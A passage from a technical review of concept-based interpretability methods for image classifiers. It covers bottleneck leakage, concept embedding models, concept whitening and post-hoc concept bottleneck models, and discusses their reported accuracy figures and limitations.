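| Graded scores | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| Hard concepts | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Either remedy alone lowers accuracy by six or seven points, and using both lowers it no further, as expected if they block the same leakage. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the jointly trained model with graded scores reached 87.6%, and hard concepts with independent training lowered this to 83.6%. An ordinary network reached 89.3% on AwA2 and 91.9% on CUB, the bird dataset, where even the leaky bottleneck was far behind.

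Havasi and colleagues attribute the loss partly to missing concepts and partly to the model predicting each concept separately. "Fur" and "scales" exclude each other, for example, but a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 will sample both a quarter of the time. They therefore predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, this reached 76.1% on CUB, better than the leaky joint model. Some of that gain is probably specific to CUB, because a model that learns which concepts occur together can learn the species lists.

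For missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units. A small extra network can estimate these units from the named concepts, which lets a user choose a prediction that rests on the named concepts alone. Comparing the predictions with and without the side channel also gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

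This is the share of the available information about the label *y* that the concepts *c* provide, where *x* is the input. A value of 1 means that the input adds no information about *y* beyond what the concepts provide.

Accuracy can come from meaningless concepts even when the concepts are hard. Mahinpei and colleagues invented 100 concepts by drawing random boundaries through images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. A head that received the exact yes-or-no values of these concepts classified digits as odd or even with 78% accuracy, and a head that received predicted graded scores reached 92%.

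They do think the gap between hard and graded scores is useful as a sign that the list of concepts needs work. In their example, a shop wants to predict which fruit will sell. Customers like acidic grapefruit and small apples, so about half of the grapefruit and half of the apples sell, and the concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" are useless for predicting sales. Graded scores might hide this by leaking information about acidity and weight. The better solution is to replace the concepts with "is acidic grapefruit" and "is small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

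### Penalising the excess

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training does not create a bottleneck, because it requires each unit to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss. Intervening on such a unit replaces everything it encodes, so correcting a bird's belly colour might also change the information about its posture.

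Their remedy penalises *I(Z<sub>j</sub>; X | C<sub>j</sub>)*, the information that unit *Z<sub>j</sub>* gives about the image *X* once the true concept *C<sub>j</sub>* is known. For a yes-or-no concept this has a simple form. The unit gets a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target:

$$L = L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = \pm 3$$

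All striped animals should therefore get nearly the same "striped" score. Training also adds random noise to the units, which should mask small differences in score that could otherwise encode extra information.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some annotated properties off the concept list and measured how much the layer revealed about them beyond what the true concepts did. The table gives this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about those properties. MPI3D is a set of images in which objects differ in shape, position and other known factors. The task is to name the shape.

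| Model | MPI3D: leaked | MPI3D: task accuracy | CUB: leaked | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Heavy penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

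The MPI3D concepts contain little information about shape, and a model whose head received only hard concepts was right 24.2% of the time. The ordinary bottleneck was right 99.9% of the time, so about three quarters of its answers depended on information outside the concepts. The heavy penalty removed the leak and nearly all of the accuracy gained from it. On CUB, the light penalty did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because the listed attributes already identify most species.

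The models with a light or medium penalty also generally gained the most from corrections. On the datasets with informative concepts, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary bottlenecks. On AwA2, however, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods performed about the same.

Galliamov and colleagues also use a penalty, but theirs appears to increase accuracy. Their jointly trained bottleneck with graded scores improved from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another image dataset. They penalise *I(X; C)*, all the information the concept layer carries about the image, while rewarding *I(C; Y)*, the information it carries about the label. This objective doesn't distinguish label information that belongs to the concepts from label information that leaks through them. A model could satisfy it by discarding the background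 of the photograph while still encoding the species in its concept scores in ways unrelated to the named concepts.

Galliamov and colleagues' evidence that leakage fell is a drop in the oracle impurity score, from 4.69 to about 2.0 on CUB. This older measure tests whether concept representations predict each other's concepts better than the true concepts do, so it covers interconcept leakage but not leakage of label information. The jointly trained hard bottleneck scored 4.31, hardly better than the graded one, which suggests that the score doesn't track what the head can use. They also found that unpenalised bottlenecks sometimes kept less information about the input than penalised ones. The accuracy gains may well be real, but they are weak evidence of cleaner concepts.

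### Concept embedding models

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) took the opposite approach and gave each concept more capacity. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for presence and one for absence, along with the probability that the concept is present. The head receives a mixture of the two vectors, weighted by that probability. A person corrects the concept by setting the probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Because both vectors are computed from the image, the selected one can still carry other information about it, whereas correcting an ordinary unit erases whatever else its score contained.

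They report task accuracy at least as good as that of standard networks without concepts, and larger gains from corrections than in ordinary bottlenecks. The accuracy gain varies between studies. Galliamov and colleagues measured 75.9% accuracy on CUB for a later version trained with interventions in mind, five points above the joint bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues found that the concept embedding model was no more accurate than the bottleneck on CUB and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

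The leakage also varies between datasets. On MPI3D, the concept embedding model revealed more about the unlisted properties than a standard network trained without concepts, as the table shows. On Shapes3D, a similar set of synthetic images, it leaked slightly less than the ordinary bottleneck about properties relevant to the task, but roughly twice as much about orientation, which was irrelevant. Parisini and colleagues consider concepts-task leakage part of the design of concept embedding models, and found that these models also have interconcept leakage, so a vector labelled "yellow belly" may also describe the wings.

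### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga later defended leakage as benign when the model remains accurate and still improves as people correct its concepts. Training can encourage this by replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values and penalising the label errors that remain. This pushes the head to work well after corrections, while still letting it use leaked information to make up for what the concepts leave out.

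Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely say what they mean by that, and that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. The second claim seems wrong for a hard bottleneck. The head receives only the concepts, so they account for the model's own output even if they explain the true label badly. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it a legitimate concern that leakage can carry shortcuts or make interventions fail on unfamiliar data, but sets it aside because ordinary neural networks have similar problems.

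Benign leakage may be worthwhile for a radiologist who corrects a few scores to get a better grade, but it is less so for an auditor who reads the scores to find out why a model gave its answer. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter a bottleneck's predicted class without altering any of its yes-or-no concept predictions. This attack worked on 57.4% of CUB test images. The model had learned the CUB concepts badly, getting 15 or more of the 112 wrong on about half the images, which may have made it easier to attack. But the attack still worked on 27% to 36% of synthetic images of shapes, where the models had learned the concepts properly.

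## Concept whitening: aligning a layer's axes with concepts

A bottleneck makes every answer depend on its named concepts, which lowers accuracy when the list is too short and encourages leakage. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, remove that restriction by transforming one layer of an image network so that a few of its axes line up with named concepts and the others can carry any other information the network needs.

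### Why concept vectors can mislead

Concept vectors work well only if the embeddings are suitably arranged. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not ensure this. The embeddings may all lie far from the origin or form an elongated cloud, and either can make the vectors for unrelated concepts point the same way.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the embeddings fall into four equally common groups. Airplanes are at (25, 24), beds are at (24, 25), and two other kinds of picture are at (15, 16) and (16, 15). The cosine similarity between airplanes and beds is 1200/1201, or 0.999. Every other pair of groups also has a similarity above 0.99, because all four groups lie in nearly the same direction from the origin.

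Subtracting the mean, (20, 20), moves airplanes to (5, 4) and beds to (4, 5). Their cosine similarity is still 40/41, or 0.98, because the data vary much more along one diagonal than the other. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that centres and rescales each activation separately, would not reduce this similarity, because both activations already have the same spread.

This argument applies most directly to vectors that point from the origin to a concept's examples. Kim and colleagues instead fit a classifier, whose vector depends on where the other pictures lie. An elongated cloud can distort comparisons between these vectors too. In this example, the widest-margin boundary between airplanes and everything else gives the vector (5, −4), and the one for beds gives (−4, 5). Their cosine similarity is −0.98, so the two concepts look like opposites.

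### Centring, whitening and rotating

The concept whitening module replaces a batch normalisation layer. It first centres each embedding *z* by subtracting the mean *μ*. It then multiplies the result by a matrix *W*, chosen so that the covariance matrix of the embeddings becomes the identity. Every axis then has a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated. If Σ is the original covariance matrix, this whitening step is

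$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

In the example, one can whiten the data by measuring how far each group lies along the long diagonal and across it, then dividing each distance by the standard deviation in that direction. Airplanes lie 6.36 along and −0.71 across, and the standard deviations are 6.36 and 0.71, so airplanes move to (1, −1). Beds move to (1, 1). The two concepts are now at right angles, but neither lies along an axis.

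Whitened data stays white when rotated, so the module can use whichever rotation aligns the axes with the concepts. It multiplies the whitened embedding by *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>, where *Q* is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. A 45-degree rotation moves airplanes to (1.41, 0) and beds to (0, 1.41), so the two axes can be labeled "airplane" and "bed".

With *k* concepts, the module looks for the *Q* that gives each concept's examples the highest average score on that concept's axis:

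$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top\, \psi(z(x)) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I$$

Here *X<sub>j</sub>* is a set of *n<sub>j</sub>* pictures of concept *j*, and *q<sub>j</sub>* is column *j* of *Q*. In the example, the rotation raises this sum from 2 to its maximum of 2.83.

In a convolutional network, each axis produces a grid of values, one per region of the image. To reduce the grid to a single score, Chen and colleagues take the largest value in each small block and average these values.

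### Training on two sets of pictures

Training alternates between the task and the concepts. For each batch of task images, the network takes an ordinary gradient step to improve its predictions, with *Q* held fixed, and updates its running estimates of *μ* and *W*. After every 20 batches, it processes pictures from a separate concept dataset and updates only *Q*:

$$Q \leftarrow \left(I + \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q, \qquad A = GQ^\top - QG^\top$$

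*G* is the gradient of the negated objective with respect to *Q*, averaged over recent updates, and *η* is the step size. This formula, the Cayley transform, keeps *Q* orthogonal. Each update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and Chen and colleagues saw no significant slowdown in training.

Concept whitening can use separate sets of images for the task and the concepts, and neither set needs the other's labels. Chen and colleagues trained networks to classify scenes from Places365, a large set of photographs of places such as bedrooms and airfields. For concepts, they cropped objects out of photographs in MS COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object marked. Koh and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs concept labels on the task images.

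The network still needs training because its later layers were trained on the old axes. The nonlinear function that typically follows a normalisation layer acts on each axis separately, so rotating the axes changes the output those layers receive. If the network is pretrained, this further training usually takes one epoch (one pass through the task data).

The concept pictures determine only the rotation *Q* and never change the backbone's weights, so the backbone learns its features from the task alone. If those features do not distinguish benches from tables, no choice of *Q* can add that distinction.

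### Accuracy on Places365

Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalisation layer in each of four pretrained networks with a concept whitening module and trained for one more epoch. They ran each experiment five times with three randomly chosen concepts and averaged the results over different positions of the module. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

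| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

All the changes are under one percentage point. The modified networks had an extra epoch of training, so the small gains may not be due to whitening. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point.

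ResNet18's accuracy varied somewhat with the module's depth, which the average doesn't show. Accuracy was about 54.0% with the module in most of the earlier layers but 53.5% with it in the 16th, one point below the original. The 16th layer had the largest drop in accuracy, but it was also where the concept axes generally matched their names best. Even this drop is much smaller than the one Koh and colleagues found on birds with independent or sequential training.

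A small loss is expected because whitening and rotation are both invertible as long as no activation is redundant. The layer therefore keeps all the information it had, whereas a bottleneck with three units would discard nearly all of it.

### Whether the axes match their names

To measure how well the module separates concepts, Chen and colleagues put it in the 16th layer of ResNet18 with seven concepts. They divided the average cosine similarity between embeddings of different concepts by the average similarity between embeddings of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.35, compared with 0.94 in a standard network. They also trained an ordinary network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts on its first few axes. Its ratio was still 0.85, so a layer can learn to classify concepts without placing them at right angles.

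Much of the improvement follows directly from whitening, which removes the shared direction that makes all embeddings look alike. Similarity between different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Together with the ratios, these figures imply that similarity within a concept also fell, from roughly 0.8 to 0.14. Two pictures of beds are then only slightly similar in the whitened space, which is plausible because only one of the layer's 512 axes represents beds.

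For a more direct test, Chen and colleagues used AUC to measure how reliably pictures of a concept score higher on its axis than pictures of the other 79 objects. They tested 14 concepts at eight depths. The whitened axes generally did better than both concept vectors fitted to the original network and that network's best single filter. In the 16th layer, the AUC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed".

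The comparison may have put the concept vectors at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues fitted those vectors by contrasting cropped objects with random images from the main dataset, which shows whole scenes. They then tested whether the vectors could distinguish one kind of cropped object from others. A vector that had partly learned the difference between a crop and a scene would do badly on this test, even if better contrasting images would have fixed the problem.

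A high AUC also doesn't show that an axis represents its concept. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis had an AUC of 0.818, but the images that activated it most showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The "bed" axis in the same layer responded to warm colours. Chen and colleagues think the early layers use these simpler characteristics to approximate concepts they cannot yet represent. What an axis appears to track also depends on the method used to reduce its grid to a score. The second layer's "person" axis seemed to pick out dense textures when Chen and colleagues averaged the whole grid, and dark backgrounds with vertical lights when they used their usual method.

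Taking the concept pictures from another dataset can cause a similar problem in deeper layers. When the task images contained no example of a concept, the concept's axis responded to things that looked similar, such as wooden slats for "bench" and tents for "umbrella".

### A few named axes among hundreds

Concept whitening shows what a layer represents and how this changes with depth, with a small loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet18 for each position of the module and compared how a photograph of a blue bed ranked on different concept axes. With the module in an early layer, the photograph ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis, but in later layers the order reversed.

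Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network uses a named axis by shuffling the axis's values among the test images and dividing the resulting loss by the original loss. The ratio was close to 1 for unrelated pairs of axis and class, such as the "airplane" axis and the class "bedroom", and much higher for related ones, such as "airplane" and "airfield". Unlike a probe, this test changes the values that later layers receive.

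The whitened layer is not a bottleneck, because axes with no assigned concept also feed into the next layer. With three concepts in a layer of 512 axes, 509 are unnamed. They resemble the residual in a post-hoc bottleneck. If someone lowers the "bed" score for a photograph that has no bed in it, the network may still classify it as "bedroom", because the unnamed axes can carry information about beds even when they are uncorrelated with the "bed" axis. Each score also summarises a whole grid of values, so there is no single right way to overwrite it.

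In slides about concept whitening, Chen, Bei and Rudin list its advantages as unchanged accuracy, better separation of concepts and ease of use. They also mention that doctors can change a model when it is wrong, but they credit this to concept-based models like those of Koh and colleagues and do not present it as a strength of whitening.

Their case study on skin lesions shows how much the unnamed axes can matter. They trained a ResNet18 to predict whether a lesion was malignant, using 9,058 images from the ISIC archive, and chose the concepts "age < 20" and "size ≥ 10 mm" because the archive recorded them. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 72.26% with the module and 71.65% without it. The whitened axis for age separated its concept better than the alternatives, but all the methods performed about equally well for size.

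Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference to the predictions, so the network did not need that axis, though it could still have used information about age from elsewhere. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no name, but Chen and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated it most and found that it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions. Irregular borders are a major warning sign for melanoma, but the archive had no labels for them. In Duke Today's *accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020), Rudin describes this as a shortcoming in the dataset that the method revealed.

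A useful next step would be to have a physician label the borders and train an axis for them. Until then, the borders are only a guess based on ten images. An auditor who read only the two named scores would have missed the network's most important feature.

### Later uses and independent tests

Researchers have since applied concept whitening outside image recognition. In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) used it in graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as connected atoms. They cite drug discovery as one of the few earlier examples. Their first task was to identify which of three ways a crystal's layers stack, and the concepts were three angles between atoms. Accuracy over 33,520 structures was 84.94% with whitening and 85.58% with batch normalisation.

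Joseph and colleagues also report that whitening made the network more robust, but their results look noisy. The ordinary network reached about 82% accuracy with 1% of the data and only 79% with half of it. More data should not reduce accuracy, so results probably vary by several points between runs, and a difference of 0.6 points means little.

In a second task, they predicted magnetic ordering with nine concepts, and the network was right 82.6% of the time. Between 73% and 91% of the structures were non-magnetic, depending on the stacking, so this may be only a modest improvement over always answering "non-magnetic". The agreement between axes and concepts was moderate. *R²*, the share of a concept's variation that an axis accounts for, was about 0.6 for the numbers of electrons in the atoms' *d* shells and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best-aligned measures of magnetic coupling. The network received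 the *d*-electron counts as input, so 0.6 is low for concepts it only had to pass along. Joseph and colleagues also found signs of overfitting on those concepts.

*Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025), which manipulates a model's internal representations to make its answers safer, uses only the whitening step of concept whitening. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) uses the whole procedure, including the alternating training, in models that reason about what others think.

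*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) pursues the same goal by adjusting the concept vectors instead of the embeddings. It adds a penalty that pushes the vectors towards right angles:

$$\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If *α* is too large, the vectors end up at right angles but no longer point towards their concepts. Vectors at right angles can still give correlated scores if the embeddings form an elongated cloud. In the example with airplanes and beds, the axes of the two original activations are at right angles by definition, yet the activations have a correlation of 0.98.

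Removing all correlation also creates a problem, because many concepts occur together. Chen and colleagues give the example of "airplane" and "sky". Accurate scores for both would be correlated, so removing the correlation must distort at least one of them. They suggest grouping related concepts and removing correlations only between the groups. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) takes a related approach, adding a constraint that preserves the relationship between a broad concept and the narrower ones under it.

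The least favourable evidence on concept whitening comes from an independent comparison in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the oracle impurity score that Galliamov and colleagues later used. On tabular data and synthetic images of shapes, concept bottlenecks consistently had the least impurity. Concept whitening had at least as much impurity as methods that learn without any concept labels, although all the methods predicted the task labels about equally well.

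Mahinpei and colleagues had tested an axis's full grid of values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this grid was less pure than a single score, so they used single scores in their main comparison, where whitening still did badly.

Leakage may not be the only reason, because the impurity score also rises when an axis fails to predict its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues report in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that in most of their trials with handwritten digits, only one of the two concepts ended up well aligned with its axis. Both studies trained small networks on simple data, whereas Chen and colleagues started from large pretrained networks, whose features probably already distinguished airplanes from beds. Training on the concept pictures can only rotate the features, so the method should work best where the task has already produced features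 that fit the concepts.

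## Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: converting a frozen network (2022)

Concept whitening still requires some training of the network, because the layers after the module have to adjust to its new axes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this by putting the concept layer at the end of the backbone, so they only have to train a new output layer.

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" aims to reduce the labelling that Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks require and the accuracy they lose. It also aims to provide a way to fix mistakes that a model makes on thousands of images, since an intervention corrects the answer for only one image.

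### From example pictures to a prediction

For each concept, the researchers fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the embeddings of 50 images that show it and 50 that don't. The SVM finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, and the concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has an embedding of only two activations, and one of the concepts is "blue-whitish veil", a visual sign of melanoma. The examples on either side of the gap are at (4, 3), with a veil, and (2, 1), without one. The boundary runs halfway between them, through (3, 2). An SVM's usual scaling gives these two examples values of 1 and −1, which makes the concept vector (0.5, 0.5). A new lesion with the embedding (5, 1) then has a veil score of

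$$\frac{0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{3}{0.5} = 6$$

Points on the boundary score 5, so the lesion is just on the veil side. Suppose a second concept, "typical pigment network", has the vector (0, 1), which gives the lesion a score of 1. If the task head has weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −2, its output is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 − 2 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of malignancy. A dermatologist who sees no veil could replace the 6 with 3, the score of the example at (2, 1), and the probability would fall to 27%.

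The task labels affect only the head. With *N* concepts, *K* classes, head weights *w* and concept scores *s(x)*, the head *h* minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(s(x)), y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{NK}\Big(\alpha \lVert w\rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert w\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues set *α* to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer concepts with nonzero weights but usually lowers accuracy. In the notes to their code, they call choosing this setting "a bit tedious" and admit that it is hard to define what makes a head interpretable.

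Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, express trained and converted bottlenecks as versions of one optimisation problem. In a conversion, the concept loss has a weight of zero and the concept vectors come from a fixed bank. The head is therefore trained without any check that the concept scores are right for the task's own images, which Schmalwasser and colleagues later tested. The head also learns from graded scores, as in sequential training, so it can use leaked information.

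### Concepts from other datasets and from text

Most of the concept examples came from outside the task's own dataset. For everyday photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from BRODEN, a dataset with labels for objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). For skin lesions, they used eight concepts from Derm7pt, a dataset that dermatology researchers had already annotated. The exception was CUB, whose 112 concepts came from its own training images.

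When nobody has labelled suitable images, the researchers use CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders map into the same embedding space. The text embedding of the word "stripes" serves as the concept vector, so the concept needs no example images. To choose the words, they look up each class in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge, and collect what it is, has, belongs to or consists of. For "cat", this gives concepts such as "whiskers" and "sharp claws".

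Deriving concept vectors from text only works with a backbone that embeds text and images in the same space, such as CLIP, and the backbone must have learned the concept. CLIP handles "red" and "thorns" well, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil". Later methods use other models to generate the concepts and surrogate labels for them.

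### How much accuracy the conversion cost

The researchers converted models for six tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The COCO-Stuff task is to recognise 20 kinds of object that usually appear alongside something else, such as cups on dining tables. The HAM10000 and ISIC tasks are to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and AUROC (also called AUC) for the skin lesions. The last column gives results for a version with a residual.

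| Task | Concepts | Original | Converted | Converted, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the converted models "comparable" to the originals on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is fair for CUB, HAM10000 and COCO-Stuff, where the losses are under three points, but not for CIFAR-10, where the error rate doubled from 11.2% to 22.3%. They also write that the conversion matched the original on ISIC, but the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. Since guessing gives 0.5, the conversion removed about a quarter of the original's advantage over guessing. Their abstract's claim that any network can be converted "without sacrificing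 model performance" is roughly true only with the residual.

Performance dropped least on CUB and HAM10000, the only tasks the backbone had already been trained on. The CIFAR and COCO-Stuff tasks used CLIP's image encoder as the backbone, and ISIC used the HAM10000 network. For these tasks, the "original" model was a new linear layer on the frozen embedding, which is the right baseline because it isolates the effect of the concept layer.

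A backbone that has learned the task may also make a short list of concepts look better than it is. The HAM10000 network had learned to separate malignant from benign lesions, so its embedding probably has a direction that nearly separates the two on its own. Any concept vector not at right angles to that direction picks up part of the network's prediction, and a weighted sum of eight such vectors could recover much of it. Repeating the conversion with eight random vectors could show how much of the 0.947 is due to the concepts.

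The converted models did better with concepts from text. Accuracy rose from 0.777 to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.520 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100, and mean average precision on COCO-Stuff rose from 0.741 to 0.755. However, ConceptNet supplied 206, 527 and 822 concepts for these tasks, compared with 170 from BRODEN. More vectors let the head use more of the embedding regardless of their names, so the gains don't show that text makes better concept vectors than images do.

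### What the head's weights look like

The largest weights mostly make sense. On HAM10000, the head links malignant lesions to blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, and benign ones to typical networks and regular streaks, which agrees with medical knowledge. The CIFAR class "rose" depends on "flower", "thorns" and "red". Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a weight may not equal the concept's causal effect on the answer, because concepts can interact.

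The weights can also expose biases in the training data. On COCO-Stuff, "dining table" is among the top five concepts for "cup", and "toilet" is among those for "hair drier". An auditor can find such a bias only if the bank contains the relevant concept.

Some of these explanations are nearly circular, though. The concepts for "apple" include "apple tree" and "edible fruit", and those for "clock" include "clock face" and "timepiece". If the head recognises a clock by its similarity to the word "timepiece", we learn little about what in the photograph it relied on. The concepts for "cup" include an unrelated one, "coaster brake" (a bicycle part), presumably because CLIP responds to the word "coaster".

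### The comparison of labelling costs

Of the six datasets, only CUB had concept labels on all its training images, so the researchers could also train an ordinary bottleneck only on CUB. They used joint training with the same 112 concepts and a linear head. With all the labels, this bottleneck reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the conversion and 61.2% for the original network. When they reduced the number of labels, the bottleneck needed about 20 times as many annotations as the conversion to be equally accurate.

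Fifty pairs of example images for each of 112 concepts make 11,200 annotations, if each image counts as one. Labelling 2,000 photographs for all 112 concepts takes 224,000 annotations, twenty times as many.

But both models used the same frozen ResNet-18, so the comparison shows how many labels one can save when fitting a concept layer to a fixed embedding. It does not test training concepts into the backbone. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger backbone in their joint model, which classified 80.1% of the birds correctly.

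The bottleneck may also have had fewer species labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that 11,200 annotations would fully label 100 images. If the bottleneck learned only from those images, it could not have seen all 200 species, while the conversion's head could learn from the whole training set. In that case, part of the twentyfold difference would come from missing species labels rather than missing concept labels.

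The count also leaves out the work of finding examples. If only 10 of the 200 species have an attribute, it appears in about 5% of the photographs, so someone choosing photographs at random would have to check about 1,000 to find 50 positive examples. A field guide or an existing dataset makes this much easier, but neither may exist for a rare sign in medical images.

### Adding a residual

When the concepts are not sufficient for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear layer, *r*, which receives the whole embedding. The prediction is then

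$$h(s(x)) + r(f(x))$$

The residual *r* is trained only after the concept vectors and the head are fixed, so it learns to correct the errors the concepts leave. Adding it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680, close to the original model's 0.701. The other results also came within about two points of the original model's, but the ISIC result has a standard error of 0.056, so it is hard to tell whether the residual helped there.

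The residual could recover the accuracy even if the concept vectors were random, so the recovery is not evidence that the concepts are useful. The converted model is a linear classifier on the embedding, and the residual changes its weights from *WC* to *WC* + *R*, where *R* holds the residual's weights. Because *R* can be anything, the sum can equal the weights of any ordinary output layer. The order of training and a mild penalty on *R* encourage the model to rely on the concepts as much as possible, but don't guarantee that it will.

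Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that on the CIFAR datasets, the residual mostly changed the answer when the concept-based prediction had low confidence, and they report that it changed predictions only to fix mistakes. Accuracy rose 16 points on CIFAR-100, so at least 16% of the answers there depended on the residual. Adding the residual doesn't change the head's weights, so they look as informative as before, but they no longer account for the whole prediction. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) raises the same objection to residuals in general, and proposes altering the concepts and the residual separately to measure how much the output depends on each. A user can at least remove *r* and see what the concepts alone would predict.

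### Deleting a misleading concept

The head has one weight for each pair of concept and class, so a person can edit a weight to change the model's behaviour on all images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a global edit, as opposed to an intervention on a single image. Koh and colleagues' bird model also has a linear head and could be edited in the same way, but they did not try this.

To test global edits, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. In one scenario with five classes, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, whereas the test photographs showed tables with cats. The edit sets the head's weight on "dog" for the class "table" to zero, which requires no images or further training.

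Deleting a large weight also lowers the scores for "table" relative to the other four classes, so the researchers scale up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. If the weights were 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wood" and 0.1 for "legs", deleting the "dog" weight would leave a total of 0.4. The other two would then be multiplied by 2.5, giving 0.75 and 0.25.

Over ten scenarios, deletion alone raised average accuracy by only about 3 points, while deletion with rescaling raised it by 9.3 points, from 65.6% to 75.0%. Fine-tuning the converted model on images from the test conditions raised it by 20.2 points, so deletion with rescaling achieved almost half that gain without any such images. The results varied widely, and in two scenarios the edit made no difference. When the training photographs of cars also showed cats and the test photographs showed dogs, the edit raised accuracy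 from 62% to 84%, as much as fine-tuning did.

With the residual, the same edit gained only 5.8 points. The researchers explain that deleting "dog" from the head leaves whatever the residual has learned about dogs. The residual therefore recovers accuracy but makes edits less effective, which resembles the problem with the unnamed axes in concept whitening.

These figures appear to cover only the class whose surroundings changed, with at most 50 test images per scenario, so one image can shift a result by two points or more. An edit could also raise accuracy on tables just by making the model predict "table" more often, and the resulting errors would appear only on images of other classes.

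### Thirty people choose what to delete

In those experiments, the researchers already knew which concept was misleading, so they asked 30 volunteers, who were machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models in nine scenarios without being told what was wrong. The researchers told the volunteers which class to improve, showed them the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it, and suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class. The volunteers learned how accurate the models were only after they had finished editing.

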